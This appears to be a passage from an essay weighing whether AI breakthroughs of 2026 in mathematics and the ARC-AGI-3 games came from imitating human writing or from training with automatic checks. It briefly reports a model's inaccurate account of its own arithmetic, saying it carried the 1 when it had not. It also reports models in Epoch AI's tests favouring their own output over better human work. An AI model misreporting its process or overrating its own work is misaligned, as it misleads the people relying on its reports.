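The reasoning models discovered how to win about as quickly as people did, whereas the deep RL agents needed far more experience. But people solved 75% of the levels they played, compared with 65% for the best model, DeepSeek V3.2, and 11% for the smallest. After winning a level, some models repeated their exact route on the next attempt, even when a shorter one had already appeared in their reasoning. This was less common in larger models and almost absent in the DeepSeek models.

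The team then used each system's internal activity to predict activity in the players' brains. The reasoning models' predictions were about ten times better than the deep RL agents' and more than six times better than those of untrained networks with the same design. The match came from how the models represented the current state of the game, not from how they reasoned or planned.

The comparison was uneven, so the result is less of a problem for the idea that brains run on reinforcement learning than it appears. The deep RL agents started with no knowledge. The participants, aged 19 to 36, had spent their lives learning about objects, obstacles and keys, and the language models had been pretrained on text about them. The models' instructions also included a general description of such games and hints about how to discover the rules. The study is therefore good evidence that a pretrained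 model with fixed weights can learn a new game much as an adult does over a few minutes. It doesn't show which kind of learning gave adults their background knowledge, but it does count against modeling adult learning with an RL agent that starts from nothing.

### From below 1% to 100%

ARC-AGI-3 is a harder test of the same kind. It was launched in March 2026 by ARC Prize, a foundation set up around the AI researcher François Chollet's tests. A player enters a small visual world with no instructions and has to find out what each action does, what the goal is and how to reach it. The games avoid language and depend only on basic notions such as objects and space. People can solve all of them, but the leading AI models scored below 1% at launch.

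The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people, so trying everything lowers it. To set the human standard, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public. At first it compared AI systems with the second-best person on each level, but in at least one level an unlucky early choice could ruin a good player's score, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize now uses the median number of actions among the people who completed the level. This standard is easier, so the launch scores and later ones aren't strictly comparable.

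By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had largely solved the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 62.7% with the standard software, which lets the model keep only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9% with software that also preserved its hidden reasoning between steps and condensed long histories. In a run with the second setup, it needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% in December with the same kind of software.

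The title of Constantin's (2026) news article, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the surrounding software, which clearly made a large difference. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that an earlier model had already tripled its scores when OpenAI turned on the same two features. These features let the model remember its own thinking, as the human players could, but they don't supply any knowledge of the games. The results therefore bear on the argument about notes, because even a very capable model scored only 62.7% when it had to rely on the notes it had chosen to write, compared with 99.9% when it could also keep its reasoning. It didn't need to update its weights in either case.

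Systems with much less computing power have also done well. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that runs an open model on a single graphics card without internet access. It tries a short series of actions to test a guess about the rules, then saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts to files it can read later. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard without training on the test games.

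These results show that an LLM can learn some new things while its weights are fixed. GPT-6 Astra invented a compact notation for keeping track of objects and planning its moves. When ARC Prize let it run code, it wrote small simulators of the games. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program for finding routes, then one that included combat and another that included moving patrols, and it checked their predictions against what happened in the game. This is a small example of building new knowledge on earlier new knowledge, which Byrnes considers the core of continual learning.

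But the model already had all the ideas it needed to describe that maze, such as walls, guards and patrols. It had to discover which of them applied and how they fitted together. The games are also closed worlds with fixed rules and definite goals, as ARC Prize points out. A student of linear algebra, by contrast, has to acquire dozens of new ideas, many of which make sense only in terms of the others. A better test of Byrnes's prediction would be a long series of games in which each level required a concept that the player had to form on the level before. Researchers could then see whether models fall behind people as the series gets longer.

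## Which explanation fits what AI discovered in 2026?

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model answered an 80-year-old geometry question. By the end of November, AI systems had also disproved the Jacobian conjecture, settled an algebraic version of the P versus NP problem and proved the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody had published solutions to these problems, so the models couldn't have found them by repeating their training text. But a new proof can still consist of ideas that people had already written down, which is what Byrnes would expect. To tell the explanations apart, we have to look at the ideas the proofs used.

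### Pairs of points one unit apart

In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid can produce many such pairs. In a grid with unit spacing, every point away from the edges has 12 others at a distance of exactly 5, because 25 equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size makes all these distances 1. Larger grids allow distances that occur even more often, but the number of points at such a distance from any given point grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better.

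OpenAI's model found arrangements that do. Grid points correspond to numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model used much bigger number systems, in which every number has f coordinates and each coordinate is a point in the plane. Its construction takes all the numbers in a bounded region and plots only one coordinate of each. Some numbers have size 1 in every coordinate, so two numbers whose difference is one of these are plotted exactly one unit apart.

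Roughly speaking, this gives Aᶠ points with Bᶠ partners each, where A and B stay the same as f grows. If n = Aᶠ, the number of pairs is about

n × Bᶠ = n^(1 + ε), with ε = log B / log A

For example, A = 1,000 and B = 2 would make ε about 0.1. The construction needs an endless series of number systems that stay about equally dense as f grows. The Soviet mathematicians Golod and Shafarevich showed in the 1960s how to get these.

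OpenAI asked outside experts to check the proof. Nine of them published a simplified version, *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues), in which ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Although ε is tiny, it doesn't shrink as n grows, so the conjecture is false. Daniel Litt, one of the nine, wrote that it did not take him long to become convinced. The simplified proof is a few pages long and requires a graduate course or two in algebraic number theory.

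### How many hints would an expert have needed?

The nine mathematicians disagree about how original the idea was. Thomas Bloom calls the construction a natural, though far from trivial, generalisation of Erdős's grid, and notes that it brought no powerful new geometric tools. Melanie Matchett Wood believes the same nine people would have found a counterexample if somebody had assembled them a month earlier to look for one. Arul Shankar, by contrast, thinks the proof shows that models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out.

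Nobody had found the counterexample partly because most people believed Erdős and tried to prove him right. Will Sawin describes another obstacle. The obvious way to generalise the grid is to pick one larger number system and take more and more points from it. Every such system gives exactly the bound Erdős already had, so nothing suggests that a different choice would help. The bound improves only if the region stays fixed while the number system keeps growing. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample and thought of doing this, but found it a "very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. He also warns that any proof is easy to call obvious afterwards.

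Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, proposes a way to measure the difficulty. Suppose an expert could reconstruct a proof in time t after receiving k bits of hints. Without the hints, she could try all the possibilities, so the difficulty is something like

2ᵏ + t

Ten bits of hints would mean 1,024 possibilities to try, and 40 bits would mean about a trillion. For the unit distance problem, Gowers suggests hints such as "look for a counterexample", "generalise the best known construction" and Sawin's "try number systems of increasing degree". The counterexample hint is worth more than one bit because experts thought it so unlikely to work. Gowers guesses that the full list would be fairly short, and much shorter than for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of a related Erdős problem, which brought unexpected tools into the field. He calls this wild speculation, and nobody has counted the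 bits.

By this measure the result fits the imitation row of the predictions table, since an unusual combination of published ideas was enough. But most people who worked on the problem tried to prove the conjecture, and a model that merely copied them would have tried to prove it too. Shankar reports that most of the model's chain of thought was spent looking for a counterexample. The model went quickly through ideas from many areas, then worked out the details methodically once it reached the crucial one. RL may have taught it to search this way, although the chain of thought doesn't show which stage of training produced the habit.

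### Three inputs with the same output

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches space near each point. If it is never zero, the map is locally reversible, meaning that different inputs close to each other never give the same output. The conjecture was that the whole map must then be reversible too.

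In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample that came from work with the company's model Claude Fable. It turns x, y and z into these three numbers:

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, so the map is locally reversible. But the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second input, the last formula gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0, and anyone can check the rest by hand. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed the counterexample with the proof checker Isabelle on the day of the announcement. The conjecture remains open for maps of two variables.

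The map is far easier to check than to find, as the mathematician Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (What's new, 2026). Three general formulas of this degree have only 360 coefficients to adjust, but their determinant could contain more than 1,300 terms besides the constant, and all of them must cancel. Tao therefore thinks brute force would have been very unlikely to find the map.

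Mathematicians later found that multiplying simple polynomials explains most of it. Suppose a map takes a linear polynomial and a quadratic one and outputs their product, a cubic. A cubic with three different linear factors, L₁L₂L₃, comes from three inputs: L₁ with L₂L₃, L₂ with L₁L₃, and L₃ with L₁L₂, so the map is not reversible. But as long as the linear polynomial shares no root with the quadratic, the factors remain distinguishable after a small change, so the map is locally reversible. The last step is to find a slice of the input space that is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. One choice works, but Tao says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for why.

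The ingredients are again familiar, and students learn about polynomial factors at school. It is much less clear how the model came to combine them. Byrnes noted that the chain of thought had apparently not been released and that mathematicians were still a bit puzzled. An explanation people work out afterwards may differ from what the model did, just as Claude said it had carried the 1 when it had added the numbers another way.

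### The oldest trick in the book

The autumn results were larger. One concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities computed from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a grid of 20 rows, each is a sum of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products. The determinant has a shortcut that takes only thousands of steps, because the minus signs let terms cancel. Leslie Valiant conjectured in the late 1970s that the permanent has no such shortcut. His conjecture, known as VP ≠ VNP, is the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP.

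Anthropic released a proof on 23 November 2026, and OpenAI released another later the same day. Both came with versions for the proof checker Lean. Anthropic's proof establishes that computing the permanent of a grid with n rows takes at least

2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) = n^(c(log n)^(1/3))

additions and multiplications, where c is a positive constant and the logarithm is to base 2. The exponent on the right keeps growing with n, so the number of steps eventually exceeds n², n¹⁰⁰ or any other fixed power.

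The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow described the method a day later in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The proof uses a variant of a theory by Volker Strassen to split the problem into two cases. It handles one with an argument about the rank of matrices and the other with diagonalization, a nineteenth-century technique for constructing something that differs from every item on a list in at least one place. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls diagonalization "the oldest trick in the book", but says that both companies' proofs first do some highly non-trivial "compression". Neither proof uses Geometric Complexity Theory, a research programme that aimed to solve this problem with much more elaborate mathematics.

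An expert could name the main tools within a day, which again looks like recombination. Combining them still wasn't easy, since specialists had wanted a proof for more than 40 years. Aaronson also thought the two proofs looked similar. That may be because the models were trained on much the same human literature, or because the problem has one natural approach that people missed.

### Proofs that people have yet to absorb

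Other results are harder to classify. On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results, and the next day Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that people appeared to have understood almost none of the proofs. One result was a faster way to multiply matrices, the grids of numbers from the linear algebra example. Multiplying two grids with n rows takes about n³ steps by the school method and about n^2.37 by the best earlier method. The new method takes n^2.25, and Aaronson says the approach is completely different. Andreas Maier reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) that outside researchers have since proved the result again. In November, OpenAI proved that no method can have a lower exponent.

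The best candidate for a new concept is a code used in the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, getting even slightly closer to the best answer than current fast methods do is as hard as the hardest problems in NP. Proofs of this kind of hardness usually encode a possible solution so redundantly that checking a few positions will reveal mistakes. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked toward a proof for most of her career, said that the model had invented "a completely new bizarre code" with a recursive construction. It was neither of the two codes that specialists would have recognised, and she thought there was a lot to learn from it. She said this on the first evening, and a closer reading might still connect the code to something known.

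The Riemann hypothesis may be an even harder case. Dating from 1859, it says that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line. If true, it puts the tightest possible limit on the error in estimating how many primes there are up to any size. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Claude raised the share of zeros known to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%, drawing on decades of human work. Anthropic didn't expect those techniques to lead to a full proof. In November Alpöge, working with Claude, had one. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that it fills more than 250,000 pages and comes with millions of lines of Lean.

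Someone who read 50 pages a day would need almost 14 years to finish the proof. A proof of that length could contain a long series of concepts built on one another, which Byrnes doubts LLMs can produce, or it could consist mostly of routine calculation and thousands of similar cases. Lean can certify that every step is correct, but it doesn't measure how many new ideas the steps contain.

### Byrnes and Patel on what the proofs mean

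In July, Byrnes argued that mathematicians who study proofs by LLMs learn something new only in the way one learns a stranger's name. Those who already know the background can quickly fit the solution into their existing concepts, and the others can learn the background from human-written textbooks. He contrasted this with the years of study his imagined teenager needs to master number theory, and said that RLVR was doing nothing on the scale of AlphaZero at that point.

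Byrnes was thinking mainly of the unit distance proof, and the experts' accounts support him there. His description is harder to apply to Moshkovitz, who found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without AI help even though she is an expert in its field. But she blamed much of this on terrible writing and irrelevant citations, and a badly written proof may need no new concepts. Byrnes's remarks predate all the autumn results, so we can't tell from them whether he would count any of these as an exception. He has said that he finds it hard to turn his view of LLMs' limits into concrete predictions, which makes the view difficult to refute with any one theorem.

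Patel (2026) draws a very different lesson in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. He now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, though earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He calls what models do in mathematics "search-and-match": they know the tools of many fields and persistently try one field's tools on another's problems. Two years earlier, he had asked Amodei why LLMs, with all their knowledge, didn't make such connections.

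Patel quotes an essay in which Ord argues that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up profound new fields. Patel accepts this, but points out that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem anyway. He also thinks this ability matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want understanding and value many conjectures only for the theories they lead to, whereas an AI company mainly wants to know whether a new training recipe works. He gives the example of the transformer. Researchers had attention before 2017, and a friend of his argues that they could have assembled the full design two years earlier.

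Patel and Byrnes largely agree about the kind of work the models did but disagree about how much such work can achieve. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel still says that models lack basic learning capabilities and that this makes them less productive.

The P versus NP problem would be a good test of how far search-and-match can go. The question is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check, such as finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Fortnow argues in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that nobody has a good approach. He compares using LLMs on the problem to "many cavemen working together to get to the moon", because there is too much to develop on the way. A reader replied that people could once have said the same of the Kepler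 conjecture about stacking spheres, which mathematicians eventually proved with techniques that took centuries to develop. The dispute is over whether an LLM can do that kind of work. Aaronson doesn't rule out an AI proof of P ≠ NP within months.

### Where only one ingredient is present

Because mathematics offers both human writing and automatic checks, success there can't show whether imitation or RLVR did more. A few other tasks come closer to having only one of the two:

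| Task | Human writing to learn from | Automatic check | How AI was doing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining a new proof | Plentiful | No | Very badly in the Unique Games paper |
| Epoch AI's own research work | Plentiful | No | 65% and 82% for two leading models, graded by hand |
| ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games | Very little | Yes | Up to 100%, with software that preserves the model's reasoning |
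| Video games in general | Varies | Usually | Not yet able to beat every game |

The paper in the first row contained both kinds of work. Lean confirmed that the proof was correct, but no program could check whether the explanation made sense, and an expert compared it to something written on psychedelics. Since there are plenty of clear mathematics papers to imitate, this difference suggests that RLVR contributed a lot to the AI's ability to prove things. However, this is only one paper, and a company that publishes 372 results in a day may not have spent much effort on the prose.

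In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. No model met that standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. In research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

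This is almost the opposite of the persistence that mathematicians admired. A model that can check its answer learns that another attempt may succeed, but the habit may not carry over to work where it gets no sign that its first attempt was poor. Patel's forecast depends on how much of AI research resembles mathematics rather than Epoch AI's tasks. Even so, scores of 65% and 82% are much higher than we would expect if all of the models' ability came from automatic checking. Imitation probably explains much of this competence, but developers also train models on human ratings of work that no program can score.

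ARC-AGI-3's games provide some evidence in the other direction, because people had written nothing about them when they came out. But the games required only familiar ideas, and outsiders don't know whether OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra on similar ones. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online shop, only by 2027. If a score were enough for AI to master any task, we would expect it to be able to do this already, though games also require fast vision and control.

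In none of these cases did a model go far beyond human concepts with only a checker to guide it. Deep new ideas are also hard to reward. A chapter of Patel's interview with Grant Sanderson, who makes videos about mathematics, is titled "The verification loop on conceptual breakthroughs can be a century long". A proof checker can reward a theorem immediately, but it can't test whether other mathematicians will find a definition useful a century from now.

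### Swarms, helpers and hidden training

Gaps in the record, such as the amount of parallel search, also make it hard to divide the credit. In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, by proving that speeds can become infinite under a smooth outside force. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours. That is roughly a hundred years of work in total, but ideas could build on one another for at most 88 hours. In Gowers's terms, if each agent followed a different hint, 10,000 agents could cover every possible 13-bit hint. That many agents can therefore replace a short hint by trying everything, but a 40-bit hint would still be out of reach.

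People also contributed in ways that are hard to measure. Alpöge is a number theorist, and nobody has published a breakdown of which ideas in the Riemann proof were his and which were Claude's. For Navier–Stokes, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. Other cases are clearer. Gowers says that OpenAI's model solved the unit distance problem without human intervention after it was given the question. Three computer scientists found a faster method for finding the shortest set of links that connects every point in a network. In a passage that Aaronson quotes, they wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra generated the main ideas with "minimal human intellectual intervention". That model is publicly available, so such results don't depend on a secret system.

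We don't see most of the failures. In Alon and colleagues' paper, Wood points out that the unit distance result doesn't show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. Litt adds that the best autonomous results so far came from running models through entire lists of problems, of which they solved some. This doesn't make any proof less correct, but the successes don't show how likely a model is to solve a problem chosen in advance. Working through lists this way also favours problems that need few new concepts, because a model is most likely to solve those first.

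The largest gap in the evidence is how the models were trained. Several of these results came from internal models, and the companies haven't disclosed how much RL those models received or which problems they were trained on. The test from the ProRL debate would help. For the unit distance proof, OpenAI could measure how much probability the base version of its model assigns to the step of letting the number system grow. Outsiders can't do this because they don't have the model.
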